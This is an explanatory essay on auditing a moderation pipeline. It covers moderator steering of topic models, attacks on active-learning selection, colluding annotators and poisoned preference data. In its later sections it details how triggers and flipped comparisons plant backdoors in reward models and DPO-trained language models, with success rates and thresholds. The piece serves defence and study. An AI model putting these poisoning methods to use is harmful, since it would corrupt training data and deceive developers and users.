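The forum team might avoid topic models and ask a language model to list the themes. The 2024 study does not test this option. Its 60 participants had an hour to label bills, either without topics or with one of three kinds of topic model, and all three models led to better labels. The best was a neural model that uses text representations from a pretrained language model, but it still produces lists of keywords.

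In the 2025 study, 120 people answered questions about a collection before and after exploring it with one of four tools. These were LDA, two tools in which a language model finds the topics unaided, and BASS, the researchers' own tool, in which a language model suggests topics and the user decides. Answers improved with nearly every tool. Automatic measures mostly showed no significant difference between tools, but human judges, who could not see which tool each person had used, preferred the answers of BASS users.

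The two unaided tools did well on the bills but were less reliable on the science fiction. For the stories, one produced a single broad topic, "Science and Technology", with three subtopics. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to guess the topics of each collection without showing it any documents. More than 95 per cent of its guesses for the bills matched official topics, but none of its guesses for the stories did. This suggests the good results on the bills came partly from what the model already knew about Congress. Much stronger models have come out since, and they may do better on unfamiliar text.

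When a tool uses a language model, an auditor would mainly look for steering in a different place, the prompt. The unaided tool that produced the broad topic works from a prompt containing fixed examples, and the researchers found its results sensitive to how the prompt was written. A user could make small subjects disappear without editing any topic, by leaving threats out of the examples or asking for "about ten broad themes". The tools also misfiled documents on their own, and one placed a text about health services under environmental efforts. A misplaced post is therefore weak evidence of steering with either kind of tool.

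### The audit

The five steps below are a proposal that combines methods researchers have tested for other purposes. None of the studies discussed here tested whether an auditor could find a malicious edit planted in a topic model. The audit requires the original documents and an honest log, so it works against a user with editing rights but not against an operator who controls both the documents and the log. It will also miss an outsider who floods the forum with posts to distort the themes, because those posts are in the collection with or without the edits.

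The team starts by logging each edit, with who made it, when, the weight or constraint applied, the size of the topic and a one-line reason. The log should also cover word filters, removed documents, prompts and the versions the user abandoned. *A User-Centered, Interactive, Human-in-the-Loop Topic Modelling System* keeps such a history as a tree of models. Its 20 test users rated their ability to remember the earlier model at 3.9 out of 5 with the full system and 3.1 with a version that lacked the tree, so the tree works as a memory aid, but its value for catching steering is untested.

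Abandoned versions matter because a user can also shape the result by choosing which model to keep. In the same study, a researcher sorting patents trained 23 models in several branches before settling on the last. That was ordinary, careful work, so having many branches is not suspicious in itself. But a user who wanted to hide a theme could train several innocent-looking models and keep one that happens to lack it.

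Next, the auditor refits the model without the edits as a baseline, using the same documents and number of topics. If the log shows changes to the word filters, the auditor also needs a refit with the default filters. *User Ex Machina* tested this kind of comparison with a baseline in simulation. It also showed, on 10,000 medical abstracts unsorted by subject, that the baseline's topics can serve as the reference. Without true categories, however, the comparison measures only how much the model changed, not whether it improved.

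The auditor then compares the two models' topics and document assignments. Topic numbers are arbitrary, so the auditor has to match topics by how similar their word probabilities are. A single overall score can easily miss a small theme. One measure in *User Ex Machina* uses 10,000 random pairs of documents and checks whether the two models agree on which pairs belong together. On a forum of 200,000 posts, merging 1,000 threats into 9,000 posts of banter would change the result for only four or five of those pairs.

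A table of where each theme's posts went is more useful. The figures here are invented:

| Theme in the refit without edits | Posts | Now in "sports banter" | Now in "moderation complaints" | Now elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports banter | 9,000 | 8,600 | 50 | 350 |
| Veiled threats | 1,000 | 930 | 20 | 50 |
| Moderation complaints | 4,000 | 60 | 3,700 | 240 |

The table has no column for threats, and almost one post in ten in the sports banter column is now a threat. Measuring only whether a theme stayed in one piece would miss this, because 93 per cent of the posts in the veiled threats row are still together.

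Losing a theme does not prove steering either. In another trial of the model-tree system, a researcher studying online tutors refined a model until she was satisfied. Her final model contained seven relevant topics that plain LDA had missed but lacked two of the eleven that LDA had found.

Repeating the comparison with different random seeds (the starting points for the software's random choices) shows how much of the difference is due to chance. *User Ex Machina* cites earlier work in which the same topic model gave substantially different results across runs on the same documents. It also describes TopicCheck, a tool that compares many runs side by side to show which topics persist. TopicCheck measures stability, and using it to detect steering is only a proposal. *User Ex Machina* did not measure how much two untouched runs would differ, so its smaller scores, such as 0.01 for one change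 to word endings, might be noise.

An auditor can, for example, fit the model ten times with the moderator's edits and ten times without them. If veiled threats form their own theme in nine of the unedited runs and none of the edited ones, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If they form a theme in only four of the unedited runs, the lack of one in the moderator's single finished model is much weaker evidence of steering. If they form a theme in none of the unedited runs, the auditor cannot tell from this comparison whether the moderator wanted to hide them.

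The main drawback is computing time. The model-tree system took 34 seconds to make ten passes through 20,000 tweets, so the 2,000 passes it used for a first fit would take nearly two hours. Twenty fits would take about 38 hours, mostly unattended, though plain LDA is simpler and should be quicker. The system's test users made about 32 edits per session, so testing each edit separately with ten seeds would take 320 fits, or 25 days. It makes more sense to remove the edits in groups, starting with those that touch the theme that disappeared.

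Finally, a second person needs to label posts without knowing about the edits or which model produced which group. In the patent study, the share of relevant documents among the top ten for each topic rose from 30 to 96 per cent after the researcher's edits, but she judged the documents herself. She may well have been right, but a user steering the model could report the same success.

The second person should label an equal number of posts from each theme in the model refitted without edits. If they label 200 posts drawn at random from the whole forum, one will probably be a veiled threat, while a sample of 50 from each theme will include 50 from the theme that vanished. A random sample is still needed to estimate how common threats are overall. Checking only the posts that the moderator's process selected would not help. In the 2024 study, two of the researchers reviewed a random sample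 of users' labels and accepted 98 per cent of them, but labels can be that good even when the overview keeps a whole subject from reaching the labellers.

This kind of blind judgement has worked in a related task. In the 2025 study, three judges compared pairs of answers without knowing which tool had produced each one, and their agreement scored 0.73 and 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Researchers have not yet tried it on a topic model that someone steered on purpose.

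If the second person marks 40 of the 50 posts from the lost theme as threats, the team should restore the theme and relabel from it, whatever the moderator intended. The result does not establish intent, because a moderator who sincerely thought the posts were banter would have produced the same table. To judge intent, the team can check the reason the moderator logged at the time and whether the other edits also made threats harder to see.

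## Protecting the choice of which examples get labelled

A moderator needs editing rights to hide a theme in a topic model. But someone who can only post on the forum can still influence what annotators read, because the acquisition function scores each post by its content.

### How the rules score a post

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, describe three common rules for picking uncertain examples. All three start from the probabilities that the current model gives to each category. The entropy rule combines them into one number and picks the posts where it is highest:

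entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If the classifier gives a post a 0.5 chance of being abusive and a 0.5 chance of being acceptable, each category contributes 0.5 × 0.693 to the sum, and the entropy is 0.693, the maximum for two categories. If a second post has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, its entropy is 0.049 + 0.150, or 0.199, so the first post goes to an annotator well before the second.

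The margin rule picks the posts with the smallest gap between their two highest probabilities. The gaps here are 0 and 0.90. The least-confidence rule picks the posts whose highest probability is lowest. The highest probabilities here are 0.5 and 0.95.

The three rules always rank posts in the same order when there are two categories, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose the forum also has a category for spam, and the classifier splits one post 0.50/0.50/0 and another 0.40/0.30/0.30. The margin rule ranks the first post higher because the gap between its top two probabilities is 0, compared with 0.10 for the second. The entropy rule ranks the second higher (1.089 against 0.693), as does the least-confidence rule. An outsider who writes posts to suit one rule may therefore be less successful under another.

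### What an outsider gains

Random selection gives outsiders influence only in proportion to how much they post. Suppose an outsider planted 1,000 of the 100,000 posts in the pool, and the team can label 1,000 posts. Random selection would pick about 10 planted posts. Uncertainty selection could pick all 1,000 if the classifier is less sure about each of them than about any honest post.

The outsider's share of the labels has risen from 1 per cent to 100 per cent. This hundredfold increase equals the size of the pool divided by the number of labels, so the possible gain is largest when the pool is huge and few examples are labelled. That is also when a team has most reason to use active learning.

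An outsider with no technical skill could waste the labelling budget by writing ambiguous, sarcastic posts that keep annotators busy for a week while real threats go unread. A more capable outsider could use the labels to install a backdoor by planting posts that all belong to one category and contain the same trigger. Annotators would label these posts correctly, and the classifier would learn to connect the trigger with that category.

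### Attacks that work with correct labels

In 2014, researchers described an attack on a classifier that separates two categories with a straight boundary. The attacker added examples close to the boundary, where uncertainty selection picks examples for labelling, and chose those that would do the most damage once labelled. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that this attacker knew far too much, including the true distribution of the data, which nobody knows in practice. They also argued that the attack seemed to depend on annotators giving wrong labels near the boundary, although the 2014 paper was not clear about this.

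They then ran a version with consistent labels, in which the attacker still knew the classifier and added one example to the pool in each round. On an artificial problem with two measurements per example, the attack made the classifier worse for the first 15 labels, but the classifier then recovered. On images of handwritten fives and sixes, the attack delayed learning much more. Uncertainty selection went from the best strategy to the worst when the attack was added.

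These experiments were tiny, with about 190 examples in the pool. Some of the planted images were a five and a six laid over each other, and a classifier trained on all the data labelled them. A person might have refused to label such an image, as Miller and colleagues suggest annotators could.

Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021), in *Double-Cross Attacks*, used real annotators to test an attack on active learning. The attacker is an outsider who can submit images and see how the classifier responds, but cannot inspect the model or change labels. The attacker adds a pattern to images that already belong to the chosen category. The pattern must make the classifier unsure, so that active learning selects the image, but be faint enough for people to ignore. After retraining, the classifier puts other images with the pattern into that category.

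The researchers report success rates above 90 per cent. On ImageNet, the planted images made up less than 0.1 per cent of the training images. The attack was weaker on two collections of smaller images, where its success rate averaged 68 and 48 per cent when the attacker could see only the classifier's final answer.

For the test with people, the researchers set up their own classifier on SageMaker, Amazon's platform for training models, which can send images to paid crowd workers. They submitted 1,000 images, 210 of them altered, and three workers judged each one. Every altered image passed the platform's default selection rule. The workers gave 98.1 per cent of the altered images the label the attacker wanted and labelled 99.1 per cent of the clean images correctly.

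The label the attacker wanted was the correct one. A worker who chose "Rottweiler" for a Rottweiler with a faint pattern had made no mistake, so more annotators or a majority vote would not have helped. The workers also had an "unsure" button but hardly used it on the altered images. However, nobody had warned them to look for patterns, and the researchers measured the effect on the retrained classifier in separate experiments, not on the platform itself.

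### How much the selection rule adds

An attacker's poisoned images can work even under random selection, so a high attack success rate does not show that the acquisition function is responsible. Experiments by Zhi and colleagues allow a comparison with random selection. Their attack, ALA, alters each planted image to make the classifier as uncertain about it as possible. They planted images amounting to 0.5 or 1 per cent of a pool, used each selection rule to pick 1 per cent of the pool in each of ten rounds, and gave every selected image its correct label.

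The table shows the final attack success rates, in per cent, for the more effective of the two hidden patterns tested. A rate near 10 means the attack had no effect, because one test image in ten already belongs to the attacker's category.

| Images | Planted share of the pool | Random | Margin | Entropy | Least confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.5% | 16.4 | 30.0 | 43.7 | 48.2 |
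| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 1% | 19.9 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 52.2 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.5% | 18.1 | 21.7 | 29.0 | 33.6 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 1% | 21.6 | 27.0 | 34.2 | 34.8 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.5% | 64.6 | 77.3 | 93.0 | 87.8 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 1% | 84.4 | 90.6 | 94.0 | 94.1 |

The study's headline attack success rate of 94 per cent is for house numbers, where random selection already gave 84 per cent, so exploiting the selection rule added only about ten points. The result for everyday objects is better evidence against the rules, because the success rate rose from 16 per cent under random selection to 48 per cent under the least-confidence rule. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The less effective pattern had no effect on the house-number classifier, whichever rule picked the images.

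The margin rule resisted the attack best. On the everyday objects with 0.5 per cent planted, it picked 36 per cent of the planted images over the ten rounds, against 89 per cent for entropy and 96 per cent for least confidence. This is probably because the attacker had altered the images to raise their entropy, and an image can have high entropy without its top two categories being close in probability. An attacker who altered the images to bring those two probabilities closer would probably do better against the margin rule.

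These figures may not apply to the forum. The classifiers were small image models, and the images the attacker had not planted were ones the researchers had degraded until the classifier got them wrong. The attacker could also read the model's internal parameters. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the planted images on a different model, even one that differed only in its random starting point, both the selection rate and the attack success rate fell to about the level of random selection.

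The attacker in Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' study could not read the model either, but succeeded with repeated access to the actual target, using up to about 520,000 queries to learn what made the model unsure. So keeping a model's parameters secret may not be enough if anyone can query it without limit.

None of these attack studies tested text. A person reading a post sees every word, so an outsider has less room to hide a pattern there than in an image. An outsider could still waste the labelling budget without hiding a pattern, but none of these studies measured how well that would work on a forum.

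### Mixing in random selection

The simplest defence is to spend part of the budget on randomly chosen posts, as OpenAI's moderation developers already do. With 100,000 posts in the pool and 1,000 labels to spend, the worst case looks like this:

| Share of labels spent at random | Labels spent on planted posts if 1,000 are planted | If 100 are planted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 |
| 25% | 753 | 100 |
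| 50% | 505 | 100 |
| 75% | 258 | 100 |
| All | 10 | 1 |

Half-random selection guarantees that about 500 labels go to honest posts, however cleverly the outsider writes. This defends well against someone who floods the pool to waste the budget, but it does nothing against someone who plants only 100 posts, because the uncertain half of the budget has room for all of them. ALA's smaller attack would fit too, because it planted 0.5 per cent of the pool, which is the size of half of each 1 per cent batch.

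The evidence that mixing selection rules harms performance little is stronger than the evidence that it protects against attack. Miller and colleagues mixed uncertainty selection with a second rule, which picks the example expected to improve the classifier most. The more often they used the second rule, up to three times in four, the better the classifier held up under attack. Without an attack, all the mixtures performed about equally well. They named random selection as another possible ingredient but did not report results for it. Their attacker planted the examples that scored worst under the second rule, and might have done more damage by adapting to the mixture.

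Random selection alone resisted their attack, but the model learned less well when there was no attack. Newer work with pretrained models suggests this loss can be small. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to find hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments. With 530 human labels, the entropy rule beat random selection by 0.002 to 0.026 on an F1 scale from 0 to 1, depending on the pretrained model. None of the four selection rules they tried beat random selection reliably.

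However, a language model had already narrowed their pool to comments about immigration, about a fifth of which were hostile. The forum's threats are much rarer, and in Kirk and colleagues' simulations active learning helped more as abuse became rarer. A team could get some of both benefits by filtering for the topic first and then choosing at random from what remains. An outsider would then have to get posts through the filter to have them labelled, but could also keep hostile posts from being labelled by writing ones that the filter misses.

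### Checking a separate random sample

Random posts in the training batch dilute the planted ones, but the team can't use them to check whether the classifier has gone wrong. A random audit sample does allow this, provided the team draws it from everything members wrote, before applying any filter or acquisition function. People label these posts without seeing the classifier's answers, and the team compares their labels with those answers.

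A small sample can miss rare mistakes. If the classifier wrongly approves threats that make up 1 per cent of posts, a sample of 300 posts has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. If they make up 0.1 per cent, the chance is only 26 per cent. Ten weekly samples of 300 would bring the chance back to 95 per cent, provided the classifier keeps making the same mistake.

An audit of 300 posts uses almost a third of a budget of 1,000 labels a week. The team can make up for most of this by adding the audited posts to the training data after scoring them, as long as it draws a fresh sample for the next audit.

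An audit of sampled posts cannot find a backdoor that nobody has used yet, because none of the posts will contain the trigger. Finding one requires testing the finished model.

### Knowing where posts came from

Checking where examples come from might expose planted examples that are correctly labelled. The forum can record which account wrote each post in the pool, when, and whether it arrived through ordinary posting, a bulk import or a supplier. The team can then compare each source's share of the selected batch with its share of the pool.

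ALA would have stood out in such a comparison. Its planted images made up 0.5 per cent of the pool of everyday-object images, and the entropy rule picked 89 per cent of them in the first round. They would therefore have filled about 45 per cent of the first batch, roughly 90 times their share of the pool, and all belonged to one category. Zhi and colleagues suggest looking for anomalies among the selected examples but did not test this.

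An honest source can also have a high ratio. A board for political satire will confuse the classifier more than a board for football scores, and its posts may be the ones worth labelling. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out the same difficulty with filters that remove unusual examples, which are what active learning is meant to find. So a high ratio is a reason for a person to check the source, but removing it automatically would probably reduce accuracy. The forum would also lose examples of new slang if it excluded posts from new accounts.

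The forum can cap how many posts from one account enter the training data without anyone having to judge the posts. With a cap of five, at most 100 of the 1,000 planted posts get through if they came from 20 accounts, but all of them can if each came from a different account. The attacker therefore needs many accounts, and running them is usually harder than writing many posts. The forum can make it harder still by treating accounts that registered together as one source.

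The cap should cover all rounds together. In one experiment by Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, 256 planted images in each of two rounds worked better than 512 in a single round, so an attacker could stay under a weekly limit and still succeed.

The cap should also be a number, not a percentage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of samples, rather than a fixed share of the training data. If classifiers behave similarly, a 1 per cent cap gives less protection as the pool grows, because it allows 1,000 posts in a pool of 100,000 but 100,000 in a pool of ten million. None of the attack studies measured how much protection caps or origin checks give, or how much they reduce accuracy.

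### Hiding the selector and hardening the classifier

Because ALA failed on other models, the team could also protect the selection by choosing posts with a private model, trained from a different random starting point, that the public can never query. An outsider could still learn which posts make the public classifier unsure, but those posts should be no more likely than others to confuse the private one. This would mean training two models. Zhi and colleagues tested the change of model as a limit on their attack, so it still needs testing as a defence against an attacker who knows about it. They suggest a different defence, which is to switch between several acquisition functions so that the attacker has no fixed rule to target.

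Limiting queries could help for a similar reason. When Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues stopped their attacker's preparation early, the attack could still work, but the pattern was usually easier to see.

The researchers also tried training the classifier to ignore small changes to images. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from above 60 per cent to 15.5 or 23.2 per cent, depending on how strong the pattern was, but accuracy on ordinary images also dropped, from 95 per cent to 90. They considered the remaining success rate high enough to do serious damage, which is surely true for a moderation system that sees thousands of images a day.

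### When a language model does the labelling

A language model can label the whole pool, so there is no acquisition function for an outsider to exploit. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label all 25,974 comments in their filtered pool for $28, while 530 human labels cost $44. On three of the four pretrained models they tried, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels outperformed those trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316.

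*DALL* (2026), which proposes a labelling tool, is more sceptical of fully automatic labels, describing them as often unreliable. It cites evidence that small models with active learning overtake language models after a little expert labelling. But the language model it names in that comparison is GPT-3.5, several generations older than GPT-5.2, so the newer result deserves more weight for current systems. The warning in *DALL* that people may rely too heavily on a model's suggested labels applies whichever model suggests them.

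If a model labels every example, nobody can steer the results by choosing which examples get labelled, but whoever writes the prompt can still change thousands of labels at once. When Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 one broad question about each comment, it marked 30 per cent as hostile to immigrants. When they split this into two questions, whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively, the share fell to 22 per cent. In comments about welfare and economic competition, it fell from 62 per cent to 34.

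The resulting errors are also harder to find by reviewing uncertain cases. Classifiers trained on human labels made between 2 and 14 per cent of their errors with confidence above 0.90. The range was 11 to 30 per cent for classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21 to 39 per cent for those trained on labels from Qwen3.5, an openly available model. A team that sends only low-confidence posts to people would miss these errors. A random audit sample would include them in proportion to how often they occur.

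Other systems keep active learning but replace the human annotators with models. In *Next Generation Active Learning*, Qi, Yang and colleagues (2026) use an ordinary acquisition function to pick the examples and five small language models to label them. Another model learns from only 50 labelled examples how to combine their answers. The combined label counts for less in training when it differs from the classifier's prediction. The researchers report results comparable to human labelling on four text collections.

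The weighting defends against honest labelling errors. It might also weaken planted examples, because an example chosen to confuse the classifier will often get a label the classifier did not predict. The same is true of the honest examples the classifier could learn most from, so the weighting might weaken those too. The 50 starting examples matter more here than in an ordinary loop, since anyone who could alter them would influence every later label.

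*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that when people and language models both label data, the acquisition function must also choose which of them labels each example. An outsider who learned how it chooses could write posts that go to the labeller most likely to misjudge them. In search, *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) uses active learning to choose which results a language model assesses, so planted documents might use up the model's time as planted posts use up annotators' time.

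The labelling model may be compromised. *BadJudge* (2025) found that when 10 per cent of their training data was poisoned, models that check prompts for toxicity passed toxic prompts 89 per cent of the time. Merging models reduced the attack success rate to near zero.

Some loops also let the classifier label the posts it is sure about and then train on those labels. SageMaker did this when Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested it, and they warned that attackers might plant examples that the classifier labels confidently, so that no person sees them. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) demonstrated attacks on this general kind of training through its unlabelled data.

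A filter that runs before labelling needs an audit as much as the classifier does. Hakimi and colleagues' filter discarded about 252,000 comments. They had GPT-5.2 label 500 of these, and it found none that referred to immigration. Even if GPT-5.2 made no mistakes, finding none in 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, or 1,500 missed comments. They acknowledge that a check by people would be stronger. At the rate they paid their annotators, one human label for each of the 500 comments would have cost about $42.

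## Vetting annotators' labels and preference judgements

Random selection and audit samples both depend on annotators labelling posts honestly. A hostile annotator can corrupt the classifier without planting any posts, and if the same annotator labels the audit sample, the damage may go undetected. The forum team therefore has to check its annotators too.

### Gold questions

Many projects mix gold questions, whose correct labels the team has already settled, among the posts they give annotators. Suppose each annotator gets 20 gold questions, half of them abusive posts, and has to label at least 16 correctly. Someone who guesses has a 0.6 per cent chance of passing. An honest annotator who labels 90 per cent of posts correctly has a 96 per cent chance.

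Gold questions catch careless annotators better than malicious ones. An annotator who wants to let veiled threats through can label everything else carefully. If 1,000 of the forum's 200,000 posts are veiled threats and the team draws its gold questions at random, a set of 20 has a 90 per cent chance of containing none. The team should therefore include gold questions on every subject that someone might want to hide. It should also replace them often, because annotators who compare notes can spot the posts that everybody gets.

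### Majority votes

If three people label each post and the majority decides, colluding annotators need at least two of the three places. Suppose 10 per cent of annotators collude and the software assigns posts at random. The chance that colluders fill exactly two places is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 0.027, and the chance that they fill all three is 0.1³, or 0.001. They therefore hold a majority on 2.8 per cent of posts, compared with 10 per cent when one person labels each post. With five people per post, the figure is 0.86 per cent. The chance is slightly lower in a small workforce. Four colluders among 40 annotators, the size of InstructGPT's workforce, would hold a majority on 2.2 per cent of posts if three people labelled each one.

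The calculation also assumes that honest annotators never make mistakes. If each honest annotator mislabels one post in ten, three votes give the wrong label on 2.8 per cent of posts without colluders and 9.5 per cent with them. The rate rises because one colluder and one mistaken honest annotator can outvote the third. Five votes reduce the 9.5 per cent to 5.1 per cent.

Majority voting fails more seriously when posts are not assigned to annotators at random. Annotators may choose which posts they label, or only a few of them may read a certain dialect. If 40 per cent of the people who read that dialect collude, they hold a majority on 35 per cent of its posts with three votes per post and 32 per cent with five, so paying for more votes hardly helps. If more than half collude, extra votes make the result worse. One person with several accounts has the same effect as several colluders, so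 the team needs to know who its annotators are.

Three votes per post would cut the forum's weekly output from 1,000 labelled posts to 333. The team gets the same result with fewer labels by asking two people and adding a third only when they disagree, since a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. With honest annotators who are wrong 10 per cent of the time, the first two disagree on 18 per cent of posts. That comes to an average of 2.18 labels per post, or about 459 posts a week.

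### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Software can estimate how accurate each annotator is and weight their votes accordingly, whereas a majority vote counts everyone equally. The software starts from the majority labels, measures how often each person matches them, recalculates the labels with more weight on the accurate people, and repeats until the labels stop changing. For a choice between two labels, the best weight for someone with accuracy *a* is ln(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)). A person who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and a person who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker annotators to outvote the stronger one.

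Software that weights annotators' votes by their estimated reliability works well against people who click at random, but it can help a patient saboteur. Someone who labels 1,000 posts and deliberately gets only the five veiled threats wrong loses half a percentage point of accuracy, so the software will still give this person's votes on threats a heavy weight. Estimating reliability separately for each subject would fix this, if the team has enough posts on each subject to measure it. It would not help where colluders are the majority on a subject, because the software would then rate the honest annotators as unreliable.

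### How comparisons train a model

Developers usually interpret the choices in preference data with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between the two scores:

probability that people prefer A to B = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the log-odds of choosing A, the natural logarithm of A's probability divided by B's. If annotators choose A 90 per cent of the time, the log-odds are ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 2.20. The difference is zero if they choose each answer equally often and negative if they choose B more often.

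A reward model is usually a language model adapted to output *r* for any prompt and answer. The training software adjusts it to reduce a loss for every comparison:

loss = −ln(probability the formula gives to the annotator's choice)

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2.20 above the rejected one, the loss is 0.105. If a hostile annotator has swapped the two labels, the same scores give a loss of 2.30, and training reduces that loss by narrowing or reversing the gap.

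Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. With this method, a false label affects the language model only through the scores.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model. It uses the language model's own probabilities as the score:

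r(answer) = β × ln(probability under the tuned model ÷ probability under the starting model)

The software puts this score into the same loss, so each comparison trains the language model directly. A lower β lets training change the model more. To express a nine-to-one preference between two answers, training has to change their relative probability by a factor of 9 if β is 1, but by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, if β is 0.1. Factors that large are possible because an answer has many words, and small changes in the probability of each word multiply together.

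### Flipping labels on one subject

Suppose honest annotators prefer the better answer in 90 per cent of comparisons. If an attacker flips 5 per cent of the labels, spread evenly across the comparisons, the better answer wins 86 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). The log-odds of the better answer winning fall from 2.20 to 1.82, and the model still learns to give that answer.

If the attacker flips 80 of the 100 comparisons on one subject and no others, the better answer wins only 26 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), and the log-odds for that subject fall to −1.05. The attacker has reversed the preference by flipping 0.8 per cent of the labels. If the attacker flips only comparisons that the better answer won, 41 of those 90 are enough.

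However, a single annotator can seldom do this. If 40 people share the work at random, each gets two or three of the 100 comparisons. A concentrated attack needs someone who can choose their own work, is the only specialist on a subject, or handles the whole file after the annotators finish. Annotators who write their own prompts can also do it, because they decide what the comparisons are about.

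The arithmetic also treats each subject as separate, but a real model learns from the other 9,900 comparisons too, and honest judgements on related subjects may offset some of the damage. A trigger removes this protection because no honest comparison contains it, so all the evidence about how to answer prompts with the trigger comes from the attacker.

### Experiments on poisoned preference data

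Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a trigger to each, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. They altered a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, in which the person who wrote each prompt also judged the answers. Without poisoning, their smaller reward model (7 billion parameters) scored the safer answer higher in 73 per cent of test pairs. With 212 of the comparisons (0.5 per cent) poisoned, that fell to about 42 per cent on prompts containing the trigger. On prompts without the trigger, accuracy was 74 per cent, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the attack.

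The finished chatbot was harder to corrupt. After reinforcement learning, it gave harmful answers to the trigger only when the attacker had poisoned about 5 per cent of the data, or 3 per cent if the training went through the data twice or the attacker kept to one subject, murder. The murder backdoor worked poorly on other subjects. A model with 13 billion parameters was no more resistant than the one with 7 billion.

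In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested an attack in which an outsider adds comparisons to a public dataset that developers download. The aim was to make a chatbot praise or criticise a named company or group, with no trigger. They added 3,500 comparisons to a collection from Reddit (1 per cent) and 2,000 to an Anthropic collection (4.6 per cent). After poisoning, the reward model scored the planted kind of answer above the original preferred answer more often, up from 22 to 88 per cent of the time on the Anthropic data and from 65 to 90 per cent on the Reddit data. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons did not change.

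They then had a language model write 32 answers to each prompt, kept the highest-scoring one and trained the model on it. In most of their experiments, one round could double the share of answers the attacker wanted, and further rounds tended to raise it again.

RankPoison, the attack in *RLHFPoison* (2023), trains models to write longer answers, which cost more to produce. From an existing dataset, it takes comparisons where the rejected answer was the longer one, drops those whose reversal would most disturb a clean reward model, and flips the ones with the biggest difference in length. According to the summary in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), models trained this way wrote noticeably longer answers without becoming much less aligned on other prompts. Nobody reading a single comparison would see anything odd about a preference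 for the fuller reply.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested the same two attacks on 22 openly available models, all trained with DPO. One attack poisoned 3 per cent of the data so that a trigger would make the model mention a company or a political subject. Mentions rose by less than one percentage point on average in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were safer in some families and more vulnerable in others. The other attack poisoned 5 per cent of the data, and helpfulness scores fell by between 21 and 58 points when the trigger was present. Honesty scores fell by at most 12 points.

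The choice of trigger mattered as much as the choice of model. For one model and one company, the increase in mentions ranged from 5 to 97 points across eight triggers, and phrases that did not fit the surrounding text tended to work best. Those phrases are also the easiest to notice, which helps reviewers who read samples of the data a little. When the trigger was a statement of the current year, the models also responded to later years that were not in the poisoned data.

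Fu and colleagues found that the logarithm of the mention rate rises linearly with the poisoning rate. They conclude that even a little poison can change a model dramatically, but their fitted lines suggest that very small amounts have little effect. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the line implies it would mention Tesla in about 0.06 per cent of answers with no poison, 0.07 per cent with 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, 0.25 per cent with 1 per cent poisoned and 4.5 per cent with 3 per cent poisoned.

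Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, used the same Anthropic data as Rando and Tramèr but trained with DPO. Their attacker trains a clean copy of the model, then uses its scores to choose the comparisons whose reversal should have the most influence. After five passes through data with 0.5 per cent of comparisons poisoned this way, a 7-billion-parameter model gave answers that GPT-4 rated 3.42 for harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5. An attacker who chose comparisons at random had to poison 4 per cent to get nearly the same rating (3.43). Lower values of DPO's β parameter made the model easier to poison.

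Without a trigger, the attacker had to poison far more of the data. Poisoning a selected 25 per cent of the comparisons had about the same effect as poisoning 50 per cent at random, and Pathmanathan and colleagues consider such rates impractical.

### Why the thresholds differ

| Experiment | Training method | Trigger | Choice of poisoned comparisons | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model only | Yes | Random | 0.5% |
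| Rando and Tramèr | Reinforcement learning | Yes | Random | 5% |
| Rando and Tramèr | Reinforcement learning | Yes | One subject | 3% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Repeated training on the best-scored answers | No | New comparisons about one target | 1% and 4.6% |
| Fu and colleagues (mentions of a company or political subject) | DPO | Yes | Random | 3% |
| Fu and colleagues (lower helpfulness or honesty) | DPO | Yes | Preferably pairs of similar overall quality | 5% |
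| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | Yes | Most influential | 0.5% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | Yes | Random | 4% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | No | Most influential | 25% |

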